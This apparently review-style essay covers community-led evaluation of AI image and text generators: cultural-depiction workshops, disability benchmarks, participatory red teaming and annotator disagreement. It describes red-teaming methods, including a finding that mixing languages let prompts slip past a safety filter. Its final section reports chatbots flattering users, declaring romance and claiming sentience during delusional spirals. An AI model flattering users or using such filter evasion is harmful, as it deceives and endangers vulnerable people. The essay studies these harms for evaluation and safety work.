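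For the 2023 study, Qadri and colleagues recruited 36 people with close knowledge of one of the three countries: 15 for Pakistan, 13 for India and eight for Bangladesh. Each attended two 90-minute focus groups with people from the same country. In the first, they discussed good and bad portrayals of their cultures in the media. In a survey afterwards, they suggested prompts, festivals, landmarks and artists that would make a good test.

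The researchers turned these suggestions into 120 prompts, rewording those that could fail for reasons unrelated to culture. "A day in Lahore", for example, might produce pictures of daylight, so it became "People spending their day in Lahore". Three weeks after the first meeting, each participant reviewed the images for four or five prompts. Each prompt had four images, two from each of two models.

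Some images failed to show their subject at all. The models could imitate Monet and Picasso recognisably, but not the Pakistani painter Sadequain. Other images defaulted to a dominant culture, though not always a Western one. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, while a prompt for Bangladesh's Language Day, which commemorates the struggle for recognition of Bengali, produced Hindi text. One participant noticed that images of "Indian cultural dancers" showed upper-caste dance forms and omitted the folk dances of more marginalised castes.

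Participants also recognised stereotypes from films and news. A prompt about Peshawar returned a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and one Pakistani participant said it left out the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork. An academic who is Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, saw only dirt and hardship in the results for the prompt "Daily life of a Dalit person". She wanted them to show songs, dances and celebrations too.

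An assessor with a standard checklist would probably have noticed the churches, but might well have missed the Hindi text and the upper-caste dances. Even among South Asians, what participants noticed varied with their caste and nationality. Only participants from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes of Dalit life in depth. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis complained more forcefully than Indians that "South Asian" had come to mean Indian.

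Participants had only limited control. The researchers chose the images and sometimes merged two suggestions into one prompt, such as a garment painted in a particular artist's style. A merged prompt is harder to fulfill, so a failure might be due to the combination. Qadri and colleagues accept that their method was "community-centered rather than participatory". All four worked for Google, which had made two of the four models, but they also criticize Google's models, which produced the churches.

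*Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility* (2025) objects that researchers often lead such evaluations and treat the evaluators as consumers. In the study, 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs wrote and edited their own prompts, as they would in everyday use. This gives a better idea of what users will encounter but makes models harder to compare, because everyone asks for something different.

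### Thick and thin evaluation

The 2025 study by Qadri and colleagues gave participants more time and more influence over the prompts. The participants were 11 people from Sri Lanka, 11 from Pakistan and 15 from India. Before the workshops, each person wrote prompts that combined an identity with a place or event they knew, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images. Participants then commented privately on whether each image was a good representation of their experience. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined.

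The workshops lasted about four hours. Participants in Sri Lanka and Pakistan met in person, and two groups in India met online. Participants discussed what they wanted from images of their cultures, refined prompts over several turns with a model, and then evaluated the results together. All four researchers worked on the reflexive thematic analysis of the transcripts and the private comments.

The main distinction, between thin and thick description, comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and was later developed by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. If a man closes one eye, a thin description records the movement of the eyelid. A thick description explains what the movement means. It could be a signal to a conspirator, a flirtation, a parody of someone else's wink or a rehearsal for one. These winks could look identical on film, so an observer would need to know the people and the situation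 to tell them apart.

A thin evaluation of an AI image covers what is visibly there, such as whether a landmark has the right shape, while a thick evaluation covers what the image conveys to people who know the place. Qadri and colleagues want both, but they complain that AI researchers often use thin measures for thick questions. For instance, an automatic test of skin tone may be a poor measure of diversity in a society where people draw their main distinctions by caste or religion.

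From the workshops, they derived five dimensions on which participants judged images. The examples below come from participants.

| Dimension | What people ask | Example | Could software score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look as it should? | Sri Lankans couldn't get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower | Often, by comparison with photographs |
| Missingness | Are expected features absent? | A Sri Lankan saw no beaches in any image, although "we are an island" | Partly; it can count beaches once someone has named them |
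| Specificity | Does it show this culture or a neighbouring one? | A Pakistani thought long dresses and hijabs looked more Arab | Partly, where people have documented the differences |
| Coherence | Do the people, objects and behaviour belong together? | An Indian saw people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, where nobody does | Only for rules that someone has written down |
| Connotation | What does the picture imply? | A Pakistani objected that every man had a beard | It can count beards and guess what they imply, but people must check the guess |

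The last column goes further than Qadri and colleagues, who suggest that incorrectness suits automatic scoring best and call for future work to test this. One obstacle to automating the rest is that participants couldn't always explain their judgements. Several could say only that an image had "a vibe", which is hard to turn into an instruction for software.

Even incorrectness can be hard to score. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu in India. They turned participants' requirements for pictures of six objects into yes-or-no questions, then had GPT-4o answer them for 300 images. GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator 98% of the time on whether a guide cane was white, but only 39% of the time on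 whether braille had a valid arrangement of dots and 46% on whether a drum's head was made of the right material. A newer model might read the braille better, but it may not do much better on the drum, because people also struggle to judge materials from a picture.

### Illustrated stories from five African communities

The South Asian studies covered only images. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to text and images together. Seven language models wrote 199 short stories about everyday life with diabetes, and an image generator illustrated them. The characters were Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa or Xichangana, and 19 people from those communities judged the results.

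Participants first worked alone on about 40 stories from their own community. They marked the words and parts of pictures that influenced them, said whether each fitted their culture, and scored every story from 0 to 100. Each community then held three discussions of about two hours. The first covered stories people had agreed on, the second those they had disagreed on, and the third the whole set.

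Some errors were obvious to anyone who knew the culture. Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories about Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa characters, and one AmaXhosa story treated umxhentso, a traditional dance, as something to eat. Other errors involved manners or language. A Xichangana participant said that wearing a hat to a hospital consultation is disrespectful, and another said the Portuguese sounded Brazilian, although the stories were set in Mozambique.

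The most useful complaint was about stories with no obvious mistakes. An AmaXhosa participant described one as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Counting errors wouldn't reveal this problem, and a model could improve its score by leaving out local details it might get wrong. Of the passages that participants marked, 86% fitted their culture, but that figure can't account for details the model left out.

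Ochieng and colleagues call this failure "omission", and it closely resembles missingness in the South Asian workshops. Their "norm violation" overlaps with incoherent behaviour. The match is encouraging, but the two sets of findings aren't fully independent. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) cites the five South Asian dimensions, and Thieme is also one of Ochieng's co-authors.

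The study also tested how well five language models, including GPT-5.5, could stand in for the participants. For Luo stories, the models' scores correlated with people's average scores at 0.82 to 0.89. For AmaXhosa stories, the correlations were 0.26 to 0.40, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

People gave the Xichangana stories an average score of 24.5, while the models' scores were mostly in the 60s, 35 to 45 points too high. The Xichangana participants agreed little about which stories were better, so no judge could have matched their ranking closely. But they broadly agreed that the stories were inadequate, and the models' scores didn't reflect that. An assessor who had checked the models against Luo participants and then trusted them on the Xichangana stories too would have reported that those stories were fairly good.

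### Realistic or flattering pictures

People who share a culture can still disagree about how images should show it. In the Pakistani workshop that Qadri and colleagues describe, one participant asked whether AI images should "wash away our sins" by leaving out the electricity poles. Another replied that ambassadors would want the best images of Pakistan, "but we want to have stray cats" and the poles.

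The same group argued about women's clothes. One participant defended images of women in traditional dress because most women wear it, and thought the pictures should represent the culture rather than a small minority. Another pointed out that every picture showed the same thing, and suggested that one image in four could show a woman from "a modern society".

A similar question came up when Thieme and colleagues worked with three disability organisations in Kenya and the United States. The representative of an American organisation for people with dwarfism discussed a photograph in which average-height people stare at someone with dwarfism. She was open to images of a future in which nobody stares, but she also wanted some pictures to keep the staring because it is part of her community's experience and history.

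People want different things from a picture. Neither side is simply mistaken about the facts, since stray cats, staring strangers, clean streets and friendly crowds all exist. An assessor who averages people's ratings may conclude that everyone finds an image mediocre when half love it and half hate it.

The suggestion about one image in four concerns the whole set of images. Disabled participants in *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) similarly proposed that generators show several different images for each prompt. But the variety has to suit the place. A participant from Kashmir said that adding women in hijabs might make images more diverse elsewhere, but in her region, where Muslims are the majority, it only repeated the dominant culture. She also wanted to see non-Muslim women and Muslim women without hijabs.

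In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), an international survey, more than 20% of participants in every country said that generative AI should never represent certain aspects of culture, such as religious artefacts. An assessor who finds something missing from a model's output should therefore ask whether people want it there before recommending that the developer add it.

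### Small samples

Whether the reactions of 37 people justify changing a product depends on the claim being made. One person who reads Bengali is enough to establish that an image for Bangladesh's Language Day has Hindi text on it, but a focus group can't establish how often the model makes this mistake. Qadri and colleagues say that four images per prompt are too few for statistical conclusions. A group of 11 Pakistanis is also too small to show what proportion of Pakistanis would mind the beards.

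The 2025 study claims only that its findings are transferable, not that they are generalisable. Generalising means inferring from a sample to a population. With a transferable finding, readers decide whether it fits another setting by comparing that setting with the original. Someone assessing images of Nepal, for example, could start with the five dimensions and ask Nepalis whether they work. Researchers must therefore describe their participants and images in enough detail for readers to make the comparison.

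Larger studies can test what small groups find, and for at least one subject, the depiction of disabled people, they have supported the focus groups' findings. Mack held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who saw image generators repeatedly reduce disabilities to crude archetypes. According to Thieme and colleagues, the archetypes included people who looked sad, lonely, inactive or incapable. Later in 2024, *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* used software to count what appeared in images for prompts such as "a person with a chronic illness", and reported that it had replicated and extended the findings. The images often showed people with chronic illnesses in hospital beds with their faces covered. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes another statistical experiment, in which four popular models disproportionately depicted disabled people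 as elderly, sad and in wheelchairs.

A skewed sample can be a bigger problem than a small one, because recruiting more of the same people doesn't correct it. The 2023 study required participants to know English, and its researchers suspect that they came largely from the urban upper classes. In the 2025 study, 14 of the 22 participants from Sri Lanka and Pakistan were aged 18 to 24, and nobody in any country was over 64. Several participants complained that the images looked old-fashioned. Older people might have disagreed, so an assessor who relied on this group alone could recommend replacing an older generation's view of Pakistan with a younger one's.

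### Group pressure

Confident speakers can sway a discussion, and quieter people may pretend to agree. In 2023, Qadri and colleagues split larger groups into breakout rooms and let participants comment anonymously on a virtual whiteboard. In 2025, they collected private comments before anyone met, as did Ochieng and colleagues. These safeguards preserve people's first opinions, but participants may still defer to others later.

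Participants can have good reason to change their minds during a discussion, such as learning that people in Skardu celebrate Nauroz with eggs. One Sri Lankan thought that after a group discussion everyone would have "a more keen eye" next time. But participants may also give way to an older or better-educated speaker without learning anything about the image. Neither South Asian study reports how many people changed their minds or why, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement came from learning and how much from deference. An assessor of the school image generator could ask pupils to rate pictures privately before and after a discussion and to explain any change in a sentence, then publish both sets of ratings.

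The organisers can influence a group too. The 2023 participants spent much of their first meeting discussing bad portrayals in the media, which may have made them more likely to see the same faults in the AI images three weeks later. The Hindi text was in the images regardless of that discussion, but judgements about exoticism or gaudy colours are easier to prompt. Showing some participants the images before any such discussion would help reveal the effect.

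A group can also agree because the people who would object are absent. One of the Kenyan organisations that worked with Thieme and colleagues held a workshop for 16 people with impaired vision, all living in Nairobi. Some feared that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, though the group also worried about excluding rural people. The organisation's representative proposed asking rural people themselves. He travelled to rural areas and met many farmers with impaired vision, although he and his colleagues had assumed that such people didn't farm. He added farming to the collection of good images.

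### Findings that go out of date

Developers replace image generators quickly, so a complaint about a particular image may no longer apply by the time researchers publish it. The churches and dusty streets in images from 2023 shouldn't be used to judge current models. The reasons behind a complaint usually last longer. For example, a guide cane should look usable in an image from any model.

Johnson and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their workshops used images from two models, but the resulting questions also exposed mistakes by newer models that participants had never seen. GPT Image-1, for example, added inappropriate patterns to the body of the mridangam, a South Indian drum. Across five models, 40% of the pictures of guide canes met every requirement, and none of the 50 pictures of Kerala's racing snake boats did. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for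 newer models are probably different, but an assessor can use the same questions to check the latest model in an afternoon.

Some faults also persist across model generations. Two years after Mack's focus groups, *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) tested on a large scale how image generators depict disability and found that they still systematically reproduce stereotypes.

The criteria also need occasional revision because cultures change. An Indian participant in the 2025 workshops remembered her mother and grandmother covering their heads, but said she no longer saw village women in Punjab do so. An assessor using a checklist written with her grandmother would now reject an accurate picture of village women with their heads uncovered.

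## Red teaming and labelling by affected communities

In most of the workshops on cultural depiction, researchers generated the pictures and participants judged them. In red teaming, a term from military and computer-security exercises, participants probe the model themselves to find inputs that lead to harmful outputs. Somebody must then label what they find by deciding whether each output is harmful and in what way. The results depend heavily on who does the labelling.

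### Expert, open and participatory red teaming

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events. In most of the exercises it describes, the organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the results so that somebody can fix the problems. The exercises differ mainly in who belongs to the group and who decides what counts as bad behaviour.

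In expert red teaming, specialists test for harms that they or the developer consider important. Microsoft's red team, for example, has posed as bereaved users and as users who intend to harm themselves, to see how chatbots respond. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) argues that this work needs emotional intelligence and people from many cultures. But even a large company can't employ someone from every affected community.

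Open crowdsourced red teaming lets anyone join. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition of the same name that began in July 2023. Participants wrote prompts that looked harmless and saw up to 12 pictures from several image generators. For each harmful picture they submitted, they answered four questions, such as what kind of harm it showed. In the first round, 214 people tried the system and 88 submitted something. More than half of the website's visitors were in North America and almost none were in Africa. One enthusiast supplied about 37% of the submissions.

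Five professional safety raters then checked each submission. They largely agreed with the participants about sex and violence, but not about stereotypes.

| Type of harm | Pictures participants put in this category | Pictures at least one rater put there | Pictures at least three raters put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
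| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |

A developer who relied on a majority vote would conclude that these models hardly ever stereotype anyone. The raters used the categories "hate" and "other harms" more often than participants did, so they may have labelled some of the stereotypes that way. But a majority agreed on those two categories for at most 42 pictures, so this probably explains only a small part of the gap. Participants had little reason to exaggerate, because they earned points when raters judged a picture unsafe. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds affect what they recognise as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their raters were probably less diverse than the participants.

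Participatory red teaming recruits people the system may harm, prepares them for the work, and gives them some influence over what counts as harm. How much influence they get varies widely.

### Students in Ghana, Nigeria and India

*Going PLACES* used Adversarial Nibbler's interface to collect prompts in regions that the competition had barely reached. The project contracted universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and two Indian cities, Mangalore in Karnataka and Phagwara in Punjab. Each university was to recruit up to 15 lecturers as supervisors and up to 200 students, who would produce 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks.

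The students attended online workshops on AI safety, then met at campus events to discuss local metaphors and symbols that a model might misinterpret. Some participants in Nigeria flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because cats are associated with witchcraft. During the 12 weeks, supervisors gave daily guidance and checked the students' submissions and labels. The researchers met the supervisors weekly and encouraged prompts that drew on the students' lives, surroundings and languages.

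The students submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful pictures, compared with 3,025 in the Adversarial Nibbler data. The researchers counted 524 submitters for PLACES and 104 for Adversarial Nibbler, but the PLACES number may be higher because the submitter's identity had been lost for 58% of the records from Karnataka. Only 83 prompts appeared in both collections.

PLACES is larger mostly because of contracts and quotas, so the variety of its prompts is better evidence for the method than their number. The prompts from each PLACES region contained between 25 and 55 languages, compared with 21 in Adversarial Nibbler. Surprisingly, culturally specific references were more common in Adversarial Nibbler (74% of prompts) than in PLACES (58%). The Adversarial Nibbler references were mainly to art, while the PLACES students more often mentioned food, places, rituals and social customs. One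 person wrote much of the Adversarial Nibbler material that has no counterpart in PLACES, so the 74% may partly reflect that person's taste in art.

The range of languages also exposed a weakness in safety filters. The researchers took prompts that mixed English with another language, translated them fully into English, and ran both versions through two filters. One filter, Perspective API, passed the mixed versions of about a quarter of the prompts it flagged in English. It also flagged the mixed versions of almost as many prompts that it had passed in English, including one about a man holding a rope. Mixing languages therefore made the filter less reliable in both directions, which would have led it to flag some harmless requests.

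### Harms with no box on the form

Students who couldn't find a suitable category could choose "Other" and explain why. About 15% of the pairs had such comments. Very few were from Nigeria, so the researchers analysed only those from Ghana and India.

Some comments described gaps in a model's cultural knowledge. The Ewe are an ethnic group in Ghana, but a request for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery produced a white man operating on a sheep. A student in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and expected to see a child touching an elder's feet, but the image showed a child shaking hands. A comment from Ghana described an image of a man waving with his left hand, which people there frown upon.

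Other comments objected to things the prompt had requested, such as worshippers wearing sandals in a temple, peacocks kept as pets (which is illegal in India), a broken mirror, or black cats crossing a road. The researchers call the gap between standard safety categories and a community's moral boundaries "normative dissonance". They leave open what a model should do about it.

It would help to record whether the user or the model introduced the offending detail. A developer can teach a model how Indian children greet their elders without refusing any requests. Blocking every picture of a broken mirror would annoy millions of people, and someone who asks for a bad omen presumably expects one. Pictures of sandals in a temple are a harder case because one person can request them to insult another.

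PLACES only partly represents its four regions. All the participants were university students, who are younger and better educated than the general population and probably see more Western media. The workshops and materials were in English. The universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid students for each prompt, which rewards quantity, although supervisors' checks should have limited careless submissions.

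### DisaBench and the power of veto

Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, gave disabled people more control over the categories of harm. Their team at Microsoft began with hands-on testing of several models and five one-hour online workshops, in which over 100 disabled people described failures they had encountered. Five working sessions then turned these failures into categories. Disabled contributors could veto any category they didn't recognise as a meaningful harm.

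The veto could only remove categories. A category also had to be observable in models' outputs, so the team would have dropped a harm that disabled people described but nobody could reproduce. The team recruited workshop participants through a network for disabled employees, which probably left out most people whose disabilities keep them out of work.

The result was 12 categories in five groups: harmful advice, representational harms, behaviour reinforcement, denial of human rights, and digital strain. Several would probably not appear on a general checklist. Digital strain, for example, means text so long or so badly formatted that it overloads people who process information differently. Behaviour reinforcement includes replies that feed an anxious or compulsive pattern. Representational harms include both pity and glorification.

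The team wrote 175 prompts covering work, healthcare and other areas of life. 94 were adversarial, and the other 81 were benign questions that an ordinary user might ask in good faith. The team put every prompt to three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which gave 525 responses. Four annotators with lived experience of disability shared the labelling. Each response went to two of them, who labelled it as harmful or safe without knowing which model had written it.

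Benign prompts led to harmful responses 13.9% of the time. A blind user who asked how to cook an egg was told to touch the hot pan to check whether it was done. A user who felt unsafe leaving the house asked what could go wrong outside and received a comprehensive list. The team wrote each prompt to probe a particular harm, so 13.9% isn't the rate disabled users encounter in everyday conversation. But it shows that testing only hostile prompts would miss many harmful responses.

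Two automatic filters caught only 1% and 2% of the responses that the annotators had labelled harmful. These filters check for content such as hate and abuse, so they can miss dangerous advice given in a cheerful tone, such as a suggestion to touch a hot pan.

### From 17.5% to 23.6%

The two annotators disagreed about 143 of the 525 responses. Among the 382 on which they agreed, 17.5% were harmful. A fifth person then judged 57 of the disputed responses harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%.

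The rate rose because the fifth person judged 40% of the disputed responses harmful, a much higher share than among the other responses. Leaving out disputed cases removes the subtle harms that the benchmark is meant to find. We can also use the published counts to work out what the rate would have been under two other rules.

| Rule | Harmful responses | Responses counted | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
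| Leave out disputed responses | 67 | 382 | 17.5% |
| Let a fifth person decide the disputes | 124 | 525 | 23.6% |
| Harmful only if both annotators say so | 67 | 525 | 12.8% |
| Harmful if either annotator says so | 210 | 525 | 40.0% |

The same labels can therefore produce a headline figure of 13% or 40%. Comparisons between models may be more reliable, since Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate and Phi-4 the lowest both before and after the fifth person's decisions. The annotators did not know which model was which, which is especially useful because Phi-4 is Microsoft's own model.

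### Why annotators split over pity and erasure

Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.31. It was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Kim, Tanase and Mallon argue that disabled people themselves disagree about where pity and erasure begin. They don't think the instructions caused the disagreement, since the same instructions produced agreement on the clear-cut cases.

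Annotators can disagree about whether a response is harmful. Suppose a wheelchair user asks for help with a speech about her new job, and the chatbot calls her an inspiration. One annotator may find that kind, while another may object because she has heard it all her life from people who expected nothing of her. Erasure means ignoring a disability where it is relevant, and people also differ about when it is. One Deaf user asked about careers and complained of getting a list of jobs that Deaf people can do. But a model changed to never mention deafness could fail the next user, who wants to know which employers provide interpreters.

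Some of the low scores probably also reflect small samples and the way kappa is calculated. Pity had only 11 prompts and erasure ten, so each kappa is based on about 30 responses. Annotators disputed the largest share of responses (33%) in two other categories, denial of human rights and advice about identity. Pity and erasure can have lower kappas without more disputes if annotators rarely called those responses harmful, because disagreements about a rare label lower kappa sharply. The contested-norms explanation is plausible, but a kappa of 0.09 on so few responses is weak evidence for it.

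### Guidelines for one community at a time

Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026), in *Harm is not Universal*, tried to build such judgements into software. They worked with disability experts (researchers with long-standing ties to each community) to write one set of guidelines for pictures of blind and low-vision people and another for pictures of people with dwarfism. Two disability organisations then helped check and refine the guidelines. Each set names six harms. The harms include showing blind people in blindfolds or other inappropriate eye coverings, and making adults with dwarfism look like infants or fantasy characters.

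The researchers took 400 prompts for each community, in which members had described how they would like to appear in everyday scenes. Three image generators produced 2,400 pictures, and two leading safety detectors flagged none of them. Five disability experts labelled the pictures and found that 32.2% of those for the blind and low-vision community and 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism broke the guidelines.

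The experts agreed with each other far more than DisaBench's annotators had. On samples of 100 pictures, kappa was 0.65 for the first community and 0.97 for the second. But the tasks were very different. It is easy to see whether a picture gives a woman with dwarfism a beard, which is one of the six harms, whereas judging pity means interpreting a remark. The experts and organisations had also settled the arguable questions while writing the guidelines, so the high kappas don't show how many members of either community would have settled them differently.

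The next step was to see whether AI models could apply the guidelines. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are really harmful) and recall (the share of harmful pictures that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Random labelling scored 0.32 on the blind and low-vision pictures and about 0.38 on the dwarfism pictures. GPT-5, given only the written guidelines, scored 0.00 on both. Results improved when the researchers gave the models labelled examples or turned the guidelines into a series of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o reached 0.50 on the blind and low-vision pictures with examples, and 0.78 on the dwarfism pictures with questions. Detectors of more general harms score about 0.9.

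These models are now dated, and newer ones may well do better. The advantage of specific questions is likely to last longer, because a community that changes its mind can edit the list. When the researchers instead trained small models on the guidelines and then deleted one harm, the models' scores on the remaining harms shifted by 16% to 23% on average.

### An audit of systems that nobody opened

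The exercises described so far all tested finished models. Singh and colleagues object that public red teaming generally limits people to judging systems already built, when they could be influencing systems still in development. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) reports a community audit that looked at earlier stages of development, carried out in a 90-minute workshop with 16 queer people at an AI conference.

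Four groups each examined one scenario: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that sells advertising based on users' disclosures, a filter for sexually explicit images, and the work of people who label hateful content. They had 30 minutes to sort possible harms under four headings first developed for risks to children online. Content covers what a system produces or removes, conduct covers the behaviour it encourages, contact covers the connections it makes or breaks, and contract covers the terms people must accept. The groups also traced each harm to a stage of AI development.

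In all four cases, participants traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The group discussing the image filter, for example, asked who had decided what "sexually explicit" meant, and worried that the definition would treat queer bodies as more obscene than others. Participants also found that the people most at risk had the least power to contest the terms. The therapy group also acknowledged that a chatbot might do more good than harm for a young person with no safe access to a sympathetic therapist.

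The workshop demonstrates a method, and its findings are hypotheses because participants didn't test any product. The scenarios told them, for instance, that the therapy chatbot had learned from therapists' transcripts, which made training data an obvious thing to suspect. Pranav and colleagues concede that their worksheets may have led the groups to similar conclusions, and that all the participants had technical backgrounds in AI. They didn't run a conventional audit for comparison, so they can't show that the workshop found anything such an audit would have missed. An assessor could still use the format cheaply, before a developer has built anything, to decide what to ask for and what to test later.

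### Whether disagreement is error or information

Many labelling projects treat disagreement as noise and remove it by majority vote. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied what this removes. They recruited 637 raters, divided almost equally among 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 pairs of prompts and pictures from Adversarial Nibbler. Each pair received at least 20 ratings, and some received 30 or more.

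The professional raters and two automatic detectors often missed bias that these raters flagged. The professionals did better on sexual and violent pictures. Ethnicity also made a difference. Of the 450 bias pairs, simulated five-person panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that panels of everyone else would probably have passed.

But the average differences between groups were small. A randomly chosen Black rater has a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen white rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance is 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. A project that hires one person from each group will therefore mostly measure individual differences.

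The study probably overstates how much people disagree in general, because the researchers chose pairs that had already divided the professionals. The researchers also didn't know the professionals' backgrounds. The professionals may have missed bias because of who they were, or because they were applying a company's written policy.

Annotators can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how different annotators judge the safety of generated images, Rastogi and colleagues asked annotators separately how harmful they found a picture themselves and how harmful others would find it. They report that the gap between the two answers was larger for white annotators than for other annotators. If a project asks only "is this harmful?", annotators have to guess whether to give their own view or estimate other people's.

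Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake, such as overlooking the sentence about the hot pan, and sometimes because one knows something the other doesn't. When they are judging pity, both may know all the facts and still disagree. Labels alone don't show which of these happened, so annotators should write a short reason for each disputed label before anybody tries to resolve it.

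### Who should settle a dispute

DisaBench's fifth rater was an experienced red teamer with no lived experience of disability. According to Kim, Tanase and Mallon, this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. If those annotators were right, the 23.6% figure is too low. Choosing this rater was odd for a project founded on the value of lived experience, and the researchers recommend using several adjudicators in future.

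The opposite worry is that people are too quick to see harm to their own group. Each DisaBench annotator gave the highest harm ratings to prompts in categories close to their own disability. This could reflect expertise or partiality, and we can't tell which from the ratings. Whether physical advice could injure someone, such as by leading them to touch a hot pan, can be checked independently of anyone's opinion, but there is no such check for the harm of a pitying response.

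Who settles a dispute should therefore depend on what it is about. Someone with the relevant knowledge should settle a factual dispute, such as a blind person who cooks in a test of advice for blind cooks. If the dispute is about values, the assessor should report the split and the harm rate under more than one rule. The developer still has to choose what the product does. It could act on a single well-explained objection where a response might injure someone, and follow the user's stated preference on matters such as whether to mention a disability. Kim, Tanase and Mallon similarly distinguish outputs that no model should ever produce from those that depend on context and community norms.

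A judgement about harm matters more once a detector applies it to everyone. The dwarfism guidelines list confining people with dwarfism to entertainment roles as a harm. A crude detector could therefore block an actor with dwarfism from making a poster for his own show. Xu and colleagues ask who should have the authority to change such guidelines, but don't claim to know. At a minimum, members of the community should be able to appeal against a guideline as well as propose one.

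Openness about disagreement can also conflict with privacy. The DisaBench team did not release individual annotations because, with only four annotators, readers might work out who said what. Outsiders therefore can't re-examine the 143 disputes. Larger panels would make it safer to publish individual annotations.

### What the work does to participants

When members of affected communities red team a model, they try to make it insult people like them and then study the insults. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of this work on 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to people from universities in Seoul. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice, and answered psychological questionnaires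 before and after.

Distress and negative feelings rose, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of about 1, where 0.8 counts as large. Participants became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group's standing. Their individual self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One participant explained that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

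Many participants nevertheless valued the work. Fourteen wanted more time, and several said they felt proud of exposing the problem or felt they were protecting others. A successful attack could leave participants both proud and hurt. When a chatbot refused to insult them, they were disappointed, but some also found the refusal comforting.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from spending 45 minutes thinking about discrimination. It also measured participants only on the day. But the researchers excluded seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma, so a less careful project might do more damage. Such screening protects people, but it also excludes some of those who have experienced the worst harm.

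In PLACES, all participants received practical tips and a list of mental health resources, but the researchers budgeted for a counsellor only in Punjab. Roughly 39% of the students there used the service. Some may have sought help with other problems, but the figure is high enough that the other three sites should have had a counsellor too.

Xu and colleagues had experts label the pictures to spare community members from doing it, and asked the community only to check the guidelines. That is sensible when the harms are visible and well defined. It would work less well for finding new harms, or for judging pity, where the experts' own view is partly in question.

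When community members do this work, *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends borrowing practices from jobs with similar strains. Actors, for example, have ways of stepping out of a hateful role after playing it. In the Korean study, participants could stop at any time with full pay, and they had a break and a debriefing after the task. DisaBench took two inexpensive measures, limiting sessions to 60 to 90 minutes and letting annotators skip categories that upset them.

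The Korean participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. PLACES paid the universities enough for an average of $120 to $150 per person over up to 12 weeks, but doesn't report how many hours people worked, so readers can't tell whether the pay was fair.

Assessors can also reduce the burden by reusing what earlier participants have found. The PLACES prompts and labels are public, and researchers can apply to see the pictures. Someone testing a new image generator for use in Ghana could run the existing Ghanaian prompts first, then ask Ghanaians to look only for harms those prompts don't cover.

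## Learning from users and public reports after release

Some harms develop only when a person uses the same chatbot regularly for months, while it stores details of their life and adapts to their tastes. A red teamer typically spends an hour or two with a model that has no stored information about them, so assessors also need to learn from users, either by collecting their reports or by reading what they have already written in public.

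### Harms that develop over months

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported suffering psychological harm or whose families reported it. One of them discussed physics and a psychedelic drug with a chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet, which no developer would have listed as an intended use of a general-purpose chatbot.

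The researchers developed 28 codes by reading the logs and had a language model apply them. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Safeguards may weaken as a conversation grows, or such messages may keep people talking, but we can't tell from the logs which explanation is right. The study also had no comparison group, so we don't know how often chatbots flatter users who come to no harm.

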